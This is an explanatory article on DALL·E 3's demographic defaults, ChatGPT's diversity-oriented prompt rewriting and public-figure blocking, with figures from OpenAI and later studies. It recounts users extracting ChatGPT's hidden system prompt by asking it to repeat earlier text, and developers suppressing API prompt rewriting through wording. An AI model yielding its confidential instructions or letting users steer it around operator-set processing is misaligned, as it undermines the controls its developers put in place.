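# The DALL·E 3 system card: who the model drew by default, and how ChatGPT rewrote prompts to change it

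## What OpenAI found before release: mostly white, young and female

DALL·E 3 was a text-to-image model, a program that generates pictures from written descriptions called prompts. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, released it in October 2023 and withdrew it in 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* gave 12 May 2026 as the date developers would lose access. Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* reported that the last dedicated DALL·E tool inside ChatGPT was due to close on 30 August.

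OpenAI trained DALL·E 3 on images and their captions, some publicly available and some licensed. When people used the model through ChatGPT, ChatGPT (which then ran on the language model GPT-4) turned their request into a prompt, and DALL·E 3 drew from that prompt. OpenAI had tuned this process to turn vague requests into longer, more detailed prompts. Most of what outsiders know about how the model depicts people comes from OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). A system card is a developer's published account of a system's tests, risks and safeguards at release.

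A prompt such as "a doctor" is underspecified because it doesn't give the doctor's sex, age or race, which a picture of a face usually can't leave open. The model fills them in from patterns in its training data. Its demographic default is the gender, race or age that people appear to have when the prompt doesn't specify it.

Image models have defaults for objects as well as people. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, prompted another model, Stable Diffusion, for household objects without naming a place, then compared the results with images it made for North America, Asia and Africa. The North American images were the closest match for 99% of the front doors and 96% of the kitchens. Defaults can also exaggerate real imbalances. Stable Diffusion's generated software developers were classified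 as white 99% of the time, while 56% of software developers in the United States are white.

### What DALL·E 2 had already taught OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried to fix this problem in DALL·E 2. In July 2022, *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was applied. The post didn't explain how it worked, but a spokesperson told New Scientist that the system added a race and a gender to the prompt, weighted by the world's population (*AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts*, 2022). Some users had already worked this out. One of them, Richard Zhang of Adobe Research, asked for a person holding a sign "that says",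 left the sentence unfinished, and got a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK".

OpenAI caused part of the imbalance by filtering its training data. Before training DALL·E 2, the company ran classifiers over hundreds of millions of images and removed those that looked violent or sexual. It set the classifiers to catch nearly all such images and accepted false positives, so the filter removed about 5% of the dataset, most of it harmless. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how staff tested the effect by training two copies of an older image model, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on the full data drew more men than women, while the copy trained on the filtered data drew almost only men.

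Staff then counted words in the captions and found that the filters had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected two causes but did not separate their effects. The original data may have shown women in sexualized settings more often than men, and the classifiers may have been more likely to flag women. The overall shift was small. If captions had mentioned men and women equally often before filtering, women would still have had about 48% of the mentions afterward. The change for "a ceo" was much larger, so a total over the whole dataset is a poor guide to what happens on any one prompt.

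For DALL·E 2 the repair was to reweight the images that survived. A small classifier estimated the probability *p* that a given image came from the unfiltered set and not the filtered one, and the image then counted in training with weight

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An image with *p* = 0.8, of a kind the filter had mostly removed, counted four times. This weighting brought the frequencies of "man" and "woman" back to within about 1% of their original values.

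For DALL·E 3, OpenAI changed the filters themselves. It loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and added narrower ones for graphic sexualization and hateful images. OpenAI says this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against drawing women, though this time it published no word counts to show by how much. In early versions, harmless prompts occasionally produced suggestive pictures, most noticeably of women, and OpenAI added further safeguards to catch them. The looser filters are an obvious possible cause, though OpenAI does not attribute the problem to them.

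### The early test

Given that history, one might have expected the new model to draw too few women. The early test pointed the other way.

OpenAI first tested a prototype, DALL·E 3-early, with two small groups, alpha testers who used it through ChatGPT and trusted users on Discord. It then analysed more than 100,000 requests from the alpha trial to count public figures, who appeared in about 3,500 images, or just under 2.6% (which implies a total of roughly 135,000). OpenAI reported separately, without giving a sample size, that images of people "tended to be primarily white, young, and female". In response, it tuned ChatGPT to write more diverse descriptions of people into its prompts.

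It is hard to tell how strong the skew toward white, young and female people was, because OpenAI shows the distribution only in an appendix chart and gives no percentages in the text. The caption says that an image with several people counts only once per attribute. On the plainest reading, a picture of five white women adds one to the white total and one to the female total, and a picture of four men and one woman adds one to each gender. The chart would then show how many images each group appears in, which can differ a good deal from the group's share of the people drawn.

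The larger difficulty is that these were pictures people had asked for. Some requests will have specified a woman, or somebody young, and the model deserves neither credit nor blame for complying. Leaving aside group pictures, the share of images showing women is

$$F = qa + (1-q)d,$$

where *q* is the share of requests that state a gender, *a* is the share of those that ask for a woman, and *d* is the share of women the system supplies when the request leaves gender open. Only *d* is the demographic default. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of the requests stated a gender and 80% of those asked for a woman. Then 65% of the images would show women even if the default were perfectly even. OpenAI published neither *q* nor *a*, so nobody outside the company can work back to *d*.

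Even *d* has more than one source. ChatGPT seems to have been expanding prompts during the trial, since OpenAI describes its response as tuning that step. Some of the youth or femininity may therefore have come from ChatGPT's wording rather than the image model. OpenAI writes elsewhere in the card that DALL·E 3 "by default" over-represents people who appear white, female and youthful, citing this same chart and one set of example portraits. That claim may well be right, but the chart alone isn't enough to establish it.

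A cleaner test is to give a model the same neutral prompt many times and count who appears. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) reports such a count for DALL·E 2 with the prompt "person": 70% of the people were men, at least 70% were white and 76% looked between 18 and 40. The race and age results match what OpenAI saw in its trial of DALL·E 3, but the gender result is reversed, since OpenAI saw mostly women. OpenAI describes DALL·E 3's biases as resembling those of DALL·E 2, which looks fair for race and age but doubtful for gender. The published data don't show whether the alpha users often asked for pictures of women or the new model, trained with looser filters, really did lean female.

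### Reading race, gender and age off a generated face

A generated person has only the race and gender that a viewer sees, so a person or a program has to judge the picture. OpenAI cites a dataset of face photographs in the sentence that reports the skew, which suggests that it used a classifier trained on that data or something similar. It doesn't name a classifier or give an error rate.

Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) introduced the dataset in *FairFace* to stop face classifiers from failing on people who are not white. They collected 108,501 photographs, mostly from Flickr, and sorted them into two genders, several age brackets and seven race groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. They had three crowd workers judge each face and kept a label if two of them agreed. The labels therefore record how a face looks to strangers, which is about all anyone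 can record about a generated face.

Kärkkäinen and Joo also used new photographs from Twitter, news outlets and protests to test a classifier trained on these photographs. If OpenAI's tool behaved similarly, its findings on race, age and gender are not equally reliable.

| Trait | Correct overall | Where it did well | Where it did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 95.7% | Middle Eastern faces, 98.5% | children under 10, 83.3% |
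| Race | 81.5% | White, 92.8% | Southeast Asian, 37.6%; Latino, 24.7% |
| Age bracket | 53.6% | children under 10, 80.1% | ages 30–49, 42.7% |

The finding about gender is the most reliable. A classifier with these error rates would report very slightly under half women if it were run on photographs of equal numbers of men and women, so its mistakes could not create a female majority. The finding about race is less certain. In the worst case, the classifier would label every misread non-White face as White, and would report a half-White set of photographs as about 64% White. Its errors could therefore explain part of a modest white majority, but they could not account for an overwhelming one.

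The classifier is least accurate on age. It put fewer than half of the people aged 30 to 49 in the right bracket, although many of the misses may have been close. All of these rates are for photographs, but DALL·E 3 also produced paintings, cartoons and 3D renders, and how well such a classifier works on those is unknown.

*Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025) also found a skew toward youth. Of the people drawn by a version of DALL·E, 82% looked younger than thirty and 2% looked older than fifty, compared with 29% and 6% for FLUX, a competing model. OpenAI's finding about age is therefore probably true, even though face classifiers are worse at measuring age than race or gender.

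### Veterinarians, beauty and disability

The card's other observations about how the model pictured people rest on example images. It has no tally of male doctors and female nurses. The nearest thing is two rows of pictures from the prompt "A portrait of a veterinarian", one from before OpenAI tuned its prompts around bias and one from after. OpenAI cites these portraits beside its chart but reports no count behind them. The better-known pictures of lawyers and flight attendants are from the previous model, DALL·E 2. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) took them from OpenAI's risk document for that model.

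OpenAI also noted a general tendency toward a Western point of view but did not measure it. This fits what Bianchi and colleagues saw when they repeated their household-object prompts on DALL·E 2. Objects with no stated location again looked most like the North American ones.

OpenAI wrote that the model defaulted to conventional ideals of beauty, and it printed three pictures to show this. Two of them are weak evidence of a default, because their prompts specify the body type. The first asks for "a fit and healthy body type" (if ChatGPT supplied those words, the ideal came from its text), and the second asks for an overweight man eating a salad. Only the prompt for the third, of three women climbing stairs, doesn't specify body type. A later experiment, *DebiasPI* (2025), gives more persuasive evidence. Its prompts listed races, or races and genders, for DALL·E 3 to draw from. The model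 favoured athletic builds, and heavy bodies made up 8%.

DALL·E 3 also tended to depict blindness and deafness literally, covering the eyes of blind people and the ears of deaf people. OpenAI shows four examples: a deaf scientist, a deaf artist, a blind woman reading Braille and a blind runner with a guide. Naming the disability brought in the stereotype even though the prompts were not underspecified and described each scene at some length.

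Longer prompts may not help much with that. Bianchi and colleagues tested DALL·E 2 after OpenAI had added its safeguards and found that its pictures of people in various occupations now showed a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features. But when they asked for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", the visibly disabled people in the pictures appeared to be listening to someone else. The pictures no longer had this problem when the researchers replaced "disabled" with "blonde".

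## How ChatGPT rewrote the prompts

OpenAI called ChatGPT's rewriting of requests "prompt transformation." In this step, ChatGPT made the people in prompts more diverse, removed the names of public figures, and described branded objects in generic terms.

### One request, step by step

If a user typed "a portrait of a veterinarian" in October 2023, ChatGPT received those words along with its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a language model. That month's instructions required ChatGPT to write four captions. Each had to open with a type of image, such as "photo" or "watercolor painting", and describe the scene in more than three sentences.

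ChatGPT also had to work out whether the request involved people and whether it left their traits open. GPT-4 made this judgement itself as it wrote the captions, following rules in plain English, with no separate program involved. The user had asked for a veterinarian without specifying gender or ancestry, and the rules called for particular care with occupations, so ChatGPT added both traits to each caption. One caption might have begun "Photo of a Black woman veterinarian in a bright clinic" and another "Watercolor painting of a South Asian man holding a cat". Both examples are invented, because OpenAI printed the resulting portraits without their captions.

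OpenAI calls this grounding: adding specific attributes so that the image model has less to fill in. For example, "a cat dancing to music" leaves the cat's colour and the kind of music open, while "an orange cat dancing to calypso music" specifies both. Grounding is harder in pictures of several people, because describing one person can change how the model draws another. OpenAI tested this with a female violinist and a male guitarist, giving an ethnicity only for the guitarist. When the prompt described him as Asian, the violinist looked Asian too, but describing him as African had no such effect on her. This may be why the diversity rule covered each person in a picture.

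Finally, ChatGPT sent the captions to DALL·E 3. Willison (2023), in *Now add a walrus*, inspected the data passing through the browser and found a message from ChatGPT to the image tool. It contained a prompt, an image size and a seed. The seed was a number that let ChatGPT return to an earlier image and alter it. The message did not include the user's own sentence, so DALL·E 3 worked from ChatGPT's wording. Users could read that wording by clicking on an image.

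ChatGPT would have added detail to prompts even without a concern about diversity. In the developer forum thread *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, an OpenAI employee explained that the company had trained DALL·E 3 on very detailed prompts, even for simple images, and that it worked best with them. But a language model that adds detail to a scene often specifies who is in it, so without a rule about people, the rewriting can introduce its own defaults. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), a study of newer image systems, includes an expanded version of "a cab driver" in which the driver has a leather jacket, a "weathered face" and the pronoun "his".

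### The rules that users extracted

OpenAI did not publish the system prompt, but users obtained it by asking ChatGPT to repeat the text before their first message. In the copies from late 2023, the diversity rule begins "Diversify depictions with people to include DESCENT and GENDER for EACH person". ChatGPT had to state these traits directly and change only descriptions of humans. Its choices had to be realistic; for example, "all of a given OCCUPATION should not be the same gender or ...". It also had to leave memes and the origins of fictional characters unchanged and follow the intent of the original prompt.

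OpenAI says the rewriting applies only to prompts that need grounding. The extracted rule has no explicit exception for a user who has already specified someone's race or gender, but the line about keeping the original intent seems to have served as one.

A language model can invent plausible instructions, so the text might not have been real. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* reported that ChatGPT returned the same text on different accounts, though OpenAI had not confirmed it. Willison extracted it independently and argued that language models are very good at repeating text from earlier in a conversation.

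In early 2024, a tweet that presented the diversity rule as part of ChatGPT's current instructions got nearly two million views. The blogger dallascard tried the same trick over several weeks and got mostly consistent results, but never the lines about race. dallascard considered several explanations and leaned towards thinking that people had made the text up.

Dated copies of the system prompt suggest that the rule was real and OpenAI had since removed it, which is a simpler explanation. On 6 December 2023, well before the tweet, the GitHub user sinsunsan (2023) saved a copy containing the rule. Conitzer and Leben, in an essay for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, quote nearly identical wording that Leben extracted on 16 December. leolty collected three more copies in *System Prompt of ChatGPT*, and the one from November 2023 also has an 80-word limit on summaries. The viral tweet had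 the same limit, which dallascard also couldn't reproduce, so the tweet probably showed an old version.

| Date on the copy | Diversity rule | Public figures requested by name |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Present | Suggest another idea, or replace the name with a generic description |
| 7 November 2023 | Present, with equal odds for every descent | As in October |
| 6 December 2023 | Present, with equal odds for every descent | As in October |
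| 20 February 2024 | Absent | Draw someone of similar gender and physique who doesn't look like them |
| 30 June 2024 | Absent | As in February |
| 3 October 2024 | Absent | As in February |

The rule was therefore in place until at least mid-December 2023 and gone by February 2024. Conitzer noticed its absence about a month after Leben made the December copy, which suggests it was removed in January. Conitzer and Leben could not say why OpenAI dropped it. They noted that the new instructions dealt largely with artists' styles, real people and copyrighted characters, and thought OpenAI was mainly concerned about legal trouble.

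The copies don't show whether OpenAI stopped trying to diversify the people in pictures or moved the instruction somewhere users couldn't extract it, such as GPT-4's training. Either way, ChatGPT's known instructions contained the rule for only about the first three months after release, so anyone who tested its pictures later in 2024 did so without the rule in those instructions.

In October, OpenAI let ChatGPT use the words "various" and "diverse" only for groups of more than three people. By November it had banned both words and added an instruction to use all descents "with EQUAL probability". It gave six examples: Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White. Caucasian and White overlap almost completely, so a model choosing evenly from the six would describe a third of people as white and a sixth as Black. The list omitted East Asian people, though OpenAI offered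 it only as examples.

For DALL·E 2, OpenAI's additions to prompts followed the makeup of the world's population rather than giving each group equal odds. Equal odds can also conflict with the instruction to be realistic. Conitzer and Leben give the example of American doctors. With the five racial groups of the US census, equal odds would make 20% of the pictured doctors Black, while Black people are about 14% of the US population and 6% of its doctors.

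Over the same period, the maximum number of images per request fell from four in October to two in November and one in December. When ChatGPT wrote four captions in one reply, it could make the veterinarians differ from each other. With only one caption, variety could come only from chance across many requests. That may be why OpenAI added the language of probability, although it gave no reason.

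### Rewriting through the API

OpenAI also rewrote the prompts of developers who used DALL·E 3 through its API instead of ChatGPT. The API returned the new text with each image as a "revised prompt". According to OpenAI's guide, which a developer quotes in *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, OpenAI rewrote prompts for safety and to add detail, and developers could not turn the feature off.

Rewriting could make a prompt much longer. One developer's seven-word prompt, "acrylic painting of a sunflower with bees", came back as about ninety words. Adding "Do not revise my prompt" made no difference. The rewriter was a language model that users couldn't turn off, so they could only try to influence it through the prompt's wording. An OpenAI employee in the developer's thread suggested telling the system that the user needed to test extremely simple prompts, and the developer reported that this worked.

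Microsoft, which sold access to DALL·E 3 through its Azure cloud service, had the same arrangement. Its *Prompt transformation* describes a language model that revised each prompt, guided by a message about safety and quality. Customers could not disable or customize the revision.

The API's rewriter also added people's ethnicities. In the forum thread *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, a developer had asked for a happy child named Kate making pizza with her friends. The revised prompt turned Kate into "a jubilant Caucasian girl who shall remain anonymous" and gave her four friends: a Hispanic boy, a Black boy, a South Asian girl and a Middle-Eastern girl. These are the same five descents as in ChatGPT's extracted rule, if "Caucasian" and "White" count as one. This is good evidence that the API used the rule too, or something close to it. The instructions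 may not have been identical, since the revised prompt also called the friends "diverse", a word that ChatGPT's November rule prohibited.

Revised prompts let researchers see what text the image model had received. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked DALL·E 3 for images of people from 206 countries doing five everyday activities, such as jogging or cooking. The word "traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the revised prompts for images showing traditional dress, and in 16.6% of the others. The rewriter was probably responsible for some of the traditional clothing, but the comparison doesn't show how much, because the image model may also have associated the same countries with traditional dress.

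### How well the rewriting scored

Before launch, OpenAI compared six ways of rewriting prompts. It tried ChatGPT with and without a system prompt tuned for the purpose. It also tried adding a second step, in which another language model revised ChatGPT's text before DALL·E 3 received it. That model was either GPT-4 or a version of the older GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a narrower task.

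| ChatGPT's system prompt | No second rewriting | Second rewriting by GPT-4 | Second rewriting by fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 (deployed) | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched with the tuned system prompt alone, which raised the score by 3.2 points, about a fifth of the 16.3-point gap between the worst arrangement and the best. The second rewriting added over 10 points even when the system prompt was untuned. OpenAI attributed its choice to trade-offs between latency, performance and user experience. The second rewriting would have added latency because users would have had to wait for another language model on every request.

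The scores are hard to interpret beyond their order. OpenAI describes them as aggregate accuracy on several sub-tasks that capture its "idealized behavior", and says they are meaningful only in relation to each other. A score of 64.0 doesn't mean that 64% of pictures were diverse, and gains in points need not be proportional to reductions in bias. OpenAI did not list the sub-tasks, their weights or the number of prompts. The half-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in the untuned row could easily be noise.

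OpenAI's demographic evaluation also scored text. OpenAI describes it as a check on whether the system added gender and race to the prompts that needed them, and in what proportions. The test prompts came from the alpha trial and from GPT-4. Scoring text is a reasonable way to develop a rewriter, because it is quick and avoids having to judge race from a generated face. But it doesn't establish that DALL·E 3 drew what the new prompts described. OpenAI had charted the people in its alpha images before the change, and the system card has no matching count for images made afterwards.

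### Public figures

ChatGPT's instructions on real people were instead meant to keep recognizable public figures out of the pictures. The October 2023 text contains two rules that are hard to reconcile. The first required ChatGPT to decline to draw politicians and other public figures and to recommend something else. The second required it to silently replace the name with a generic description that kept only the person's gender and physique, even if the user had asked it to leave the prompt alone. This second rule also covered misspelled names, such as "Barake Obema". ChatGPT also had to avoid revealing titles, so a president became a "politician" and the Pope a "religious figure".

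In OpenAI's three examples, ChatGPT replaced Kim Jong-un, playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii, with "a political leader"; LeBron James, riding in the Kentucky Derby, with "a professional basketball player"; and Nelson Mandela, in a Black Panther suit, with "a well-respected elderly black politician". The Mandela description preserved much more than gender and physique. OpenAI used these examples to show that the prototype, DALL·E 3-early, sometimes drew public figures whom nobody had explicitly requested, and that even a prompt for "a famous pop-star" could produce a real one.

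Removing the name was therefore not enough. For the released version, DALL·E 3-launch, OpenAI added refusals by ChatGPT, a longer blocklist of names and a classifier that checked finished images for public figures. OpenAI then ran two tests.

In one test, GPT-4 wrote 500 prompts asking for images of public figures. OpenAI used a face detector, GPT-4's image recognition and human reviewers to identify who appeared in the results. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the images from DALL·E 3-early and in none from DALL·E 3-launch. The 2.5% figure is surprisingly low, given that every prompt asked for a public figure and OpenAI says the prototype could draw them "reliably". Presumably the model could do so on its own, but the protections around the prototype already stopped most attempts. If each prompt produced one image, the true rate for DALL·E 3-launch could still be as high as about 0.6%.

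The second test used 500 real prompts from the alpha trial that OpenAI had already found likely to produce public figures. OpenAI reported these results only for DALL·E 3-launch:

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% |
| The image component refused | 29.0% |
| Image without a public figure | 36.5% |
| Image with a public figure | about 0.7% |

Nearly two-thirds of these requests produced no picture. About one in fifty of the pictures that reached the user showed a public figure. The test has no baseline from the prototype, so it can't show how much the new protections helped on real requests.

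Neither test isolates the effect of rewriting, because OpenAI changed the refusals, the blocklist, the rewriting and the output classifier together and did not report a run with any one of them switched off. In some of the 36.5%, ChatGPT must have replaced a name and DALL·E 3 must have drawn a stranger. Other requests might not have produced a public figure anyway.

OpenAI relaxed its approach in stages. By February 2024, it no longer instructed ChatGPT to refuse requests for public figures. ChatGPT was supposed to draw someone of similar gender and build who didn't look like the person named. The larger change came in March 2025, when OpenAI introduced an image generator built into its GPT-4o model. In its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it had tried to prevent any image of a public figure with the DALL·E models, but would no longer block images of adult public figures,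 who could opt out. It said the change would allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses. OpenAI still sought to block photorealistic images of public figures who were minors, as well as images that broke its rules on violence, hate or erotic content.

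## Who appeared in the images after release

OpenAI's original system card showed the skew in DALL·E 3's pictures only as a chart. The company published percentages in March 2025, when it introduced the model's successor, 4o image generation, and compared the two. OpenAI gave both systems underspecified prompts, some for one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and others for a group, such as three construction workers.

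| Share of people | DALL·E 3, one person | 4o, one person | DALL·E 3, groups | 4o, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| Female | 14% | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
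| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Medium skin | 10% | 29% | 9% | 24% |
| Dark skin | 0% | 12% | 3% | 15% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The gender figures for DALL·E 3's groups add up to 96%, although OpenAI says it scaled its numbers to total 100% because the chat model sometimes answered a prompt without calling DALL·E 3. It does not explain the missing 4%. OpenAI's remark about the chat model shows that prompts passed through it before reaching DALL·E 3, as in ChatGPT, so the results describe the two models together, including any prompt rewriting in use at the time.

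Before release, OpenAI had described the people in its alpha testers' images as mostly female. In a later test with neutral prompts, 86% of the people shown alone were male. This makes it more likely that the testers' own requests accounted for many of the women, but it doesn't prove it. ChatGPT's instructions had changed in the meantime, and the share of men depends heavily on which prompts are used. Prompts about construction workers, for example, would probably produce more men than prompts about nurses, and OpenAI published only a few of the prompts on its list.

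The faces were still mostly white, however, with 90% classified as white. OpenAI sorted faces into the same seven race groups as Kärkkäinen and Joo, so it probably used their classifier or a similar one. That classifier misses some white faces and would label only about 93% of an all-white set as white, which is close to DALL·E 3's result. OpenAI gave no figures for age, the remaining part of its early finding.

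DALL·E 3's successor, 4o image generation, drew a wider range of people, most obviously by increasing the share who looked Black. But the share who looked East Asian fell, both in single portraits and in groups. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting, because OpenAI changed the whole system at once. DALL·E 3 was a separate diffusion model, which makes a picture by gradually removing noise, while 4o image generation is part of the chat model itself.

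### Asking for the same thing again

An overall result of 86% male could arise in two ways. A model might draw a man every time for 86 of 100 prompts and a woman every time for the other 14, or it might draw a woman about one time in seven whatever the prompt. To tell these apart, OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times and reported two more measures.

The heterogeneous output frequency is the share of prompts that yield more than one value of a trait across the 20 tries. Nineteen men and one woman count as varied, just as ten of each do. Shannon entropy measures how even the mix is. If there are *k* groups and a share *pᵢ* of the people belong to group *i*, the entropy is

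$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i .$$

Dividing by log *k* puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. Twenty men score 0, eighteen men and two women score 0.47, and ten of each score 1.

| Trait and type of prompt | DALL·E 3: prompts that varied | DALL·E 3: entropy | 4o: prompts that varied | 4o: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, one person | 35% | 0.17 | 46% | 0.27 |
| Gender, groups | 95% | 0.82 | 100% | 0.95 |
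| Race, one person | 52% | 0.13 | 85% | 0.36 |
| Race, groups | 80% | 0.27 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Skin tone, one person | 61% | 0.18 | 96% | 0.50 |
| Skin tone, groups | 89% | 0.26 | 100% | 0.61 |

Across repeated tries, DALL·E 3 drew both men and women for only 35% of the single-person prompts. If every prompt had the same 14% chance of producing a woman on each try, about 95% of them would have produced both. For most prompts, then, the model kept drawing the same gender, and a user who wanted the other gender would have gained little by asking again.

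The reported entropy of 0.17 probably fits this too, though OpenAI does not say how it combined the prompts. An overall split of 86 to 14 has an entropy of about 0.58. Most likely, OpenAI calculated the entropy of each prompt's 20 pictures and then averaged the results, which cannot give a higher number than pooling all the pictures. All twelve entropies in the table are lower than those calculated from the pooled percentages. If OpenAI did average by prompt, the 65% of prompts whose pictures never varied each scored 0 and the others averaged about 0.49, which is roughly the entropy of eighteen people of one gender and two of the other.

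Race varied in more prompts than gender did, but only slightly in each. For example, a set of nineteen white people and one Black person counts as varied but has an entropy of only 0.10. Images of people who did not look white were also concentrated in certain prompts. If every picture had had a 10% chance of showing such a person, about 88% of prompts would have varied by race, but only 52% did.

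The high scores for groups partly reflect the larger number of people in each picture. Twenty pictures of three construction workers contain sixty people, so there are many more chances for one of them to differ than in twenty pictures of one.

### Hospital executives

Gisselbaek, Berger-Estilita and colleagues published their prompts and counts in *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* (2025), which makes the same pattern easier to see. In October 2024, they used DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT to request a photo of the face of a hospital's chief executive, chief financial officer, chief medical officer or chief nursing officer, and collected 100 pictures for each role. Two reviewers labelled the pictures.

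Of the 400 people, 86.5% were men and 94.5% were white, very close to OpenAI's figures. All 300 of the chief executives, financial officers and medical officers were men. The 54 women were all chief nursing officers. The gender entropy of all 400 pictures together is 0.57. The average of the four jobs' separate entropies is 0.25, because the three all-male jobs score 0. OpenAI's results show the same kind of gap.

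In American hospitals, men make up 73% of chief executives, 65% of chief financial officers and 86% of chief medical officers, but only 9% of chief nursing officers. Men made up 46% of the chief nursing officers that DALL·E 3 drew. The model therefore added men even to a job that women dominate, which reduced the existing imbalance instead of exaggerating it. Gisselbaek and colleagues found no published data on the race of people in these posts, so the 94.5% can't be compared with a real-world figure.

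DALL·E 3 was also the least varied of the three image models they tested. The executives Midjourney drew were 69.5% men and 75% white, and those Google's Imagen 3 drew were 50.3% men and 51.5% white. The reviewers judged 48.5% of DALL·E 3's executives to be 40 or under, compared with 21.3% for Midjourney and 27% for Imagen 3. This lends some support to OpenAI's early finding that DALL·E 3 tended to draw young people, although the reviewers disagreed about age in nearly a fifth of all the pictures.

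### Female chief executives and male nurses

Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, got almost the opposite result from these two counts. They used the API to request ten pictures of each of five occupations in short scenes, such as "A CEO in an office" and "A nurse at work". They don't date the pictures, though they consulted documentation for some of the other models in August 2025.

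| Occupation | Women | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 70% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Nurse | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Software engineer | 60% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Teacher | 70% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Athlete | 90% | 60% | 30% | 10% |

Averaged over the five jobs, 64% of the people were women and 4% were white. The race percentages leave out rarer labels such as Latino and Middle Eastern. The images reversed gender stereotypes for four of the five jobs, with mostly women as chief executives, software engineers and athletes, and mostly men as nurses.

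Raza and colleagues seem to have tested DALL·E 3, since the code in their paper's appendix requests "dall-e-3" by name. However, they class the model as autoregressive, meaning that it builds an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it. OpenAI describes 4o image generation this way, but calls DALL·E a diffusion model. The discrepancy is probably just a slip in the paper, but it is a reason to replicate the result.

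Raza and colleagues then added an instruction to each prompt that asked for a single person and for diversity "across the batch", and told the system to avoid stereotypes. The chief executives became more racially mixed (40% Asian, 20% Black and 40% white), but all of them were now women. The software engineers were now all Asian women. In the published code, each request is separate, so the system could not have known what it had drawn in the rest of the batch. ChatGPT faced the same difficulty once OpenAI had limited it to one caption per request. Avoiding the male stereotype separately in each request may have led the system to draw a woman every time, though this is a guess about the cause.

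This experiment tested a diversity instruction that users added themselves, not OpenAI's rewriting, which the API applied with or without that instruction.

### Why the counts disagree

With only ten pictures per job, seven female chief executives don't show that DALL·E 3 preferred women for the role. A model that drew women half the time would produce at least seven women in ten pictures about one time in six. The difference between the two studies is too large to attribute to chance, however. If the probability of a female chief executive had been the same in both, a gap as wide as none in 100 and seven in 10 would occur less than once in 100 million tries.

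Labelling is not a good explanation either. Gisselbaek's reviewers disagreed about gender in one of 1,200 pictures. Race is harder to judge, but Raza's annotators labelled at least 90% of the chief executives from each of the four competing models as white. They were evidently willing to use that label, and DALL·E 3's pictures looked different to them.

The wording of the prompt matters. In the hospital study, changing only the job title, with the same interface, month and reviewers, reduced the share of men from 100% to 46%. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, also found that bias varied between prompts, in 1,344 images from DALL·E (the abstract doesn't give the version), Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. No one has tested whether changing the prompt from a hospital chief executive's face to "A CEO in an office"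 is enough to change the result from all men to mostly women. It seems unlikely to explain the difference in race as well.

That leaves the interface and the date, which are harder to separate. The hospital pictures came from ChatGPT in October 2024, at least eight months after the diversity rule had disappeared from its known instructions. OpenAI's comparison also went through a chat model, and if the company ran it shortly before publishing, the rule had disappeared well before then too. Raza's pictures came from the API, where revised prompts had at one time added descents much like those in the rule. Perhaps the API kept doing this after ChatGPT stopped. The male nurses and female chief executives would fit prompts rewritten to avoid stereotypes.

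This is the most attractive explanation, but the later form of the rule specified equal probability for every descent, and a rewriter that followed it would not have produced groups that were 60% to 100% Asian. A language model can be bad at choosing at random, particularly when it handles each request separately and can't see its earlier choices. Raza's categories also combine East Asian and South Asian people, and South Asian was one of the descents the rule listed. The revised prompts would show whether DALL·E 3 received the word "Asian" or added the trait itself. The API returned those prompts with the pictures, but Raza and colleagues do not list them among their dataset's fields.

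None of these researchers compared pictures made with and without rewriting, so their counts can't show how much rewriting changed the pictures. OpenAI reported no such comparison before release either. Researchers could have reasonably approximated one by running the same prompts through the API with and without the wording that one developer said suppressed rewriting, a few hundred times each. They could also have run one set of prompts in ChatGPT before and after the rule disappeared in early 2024.

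### The record since 2025

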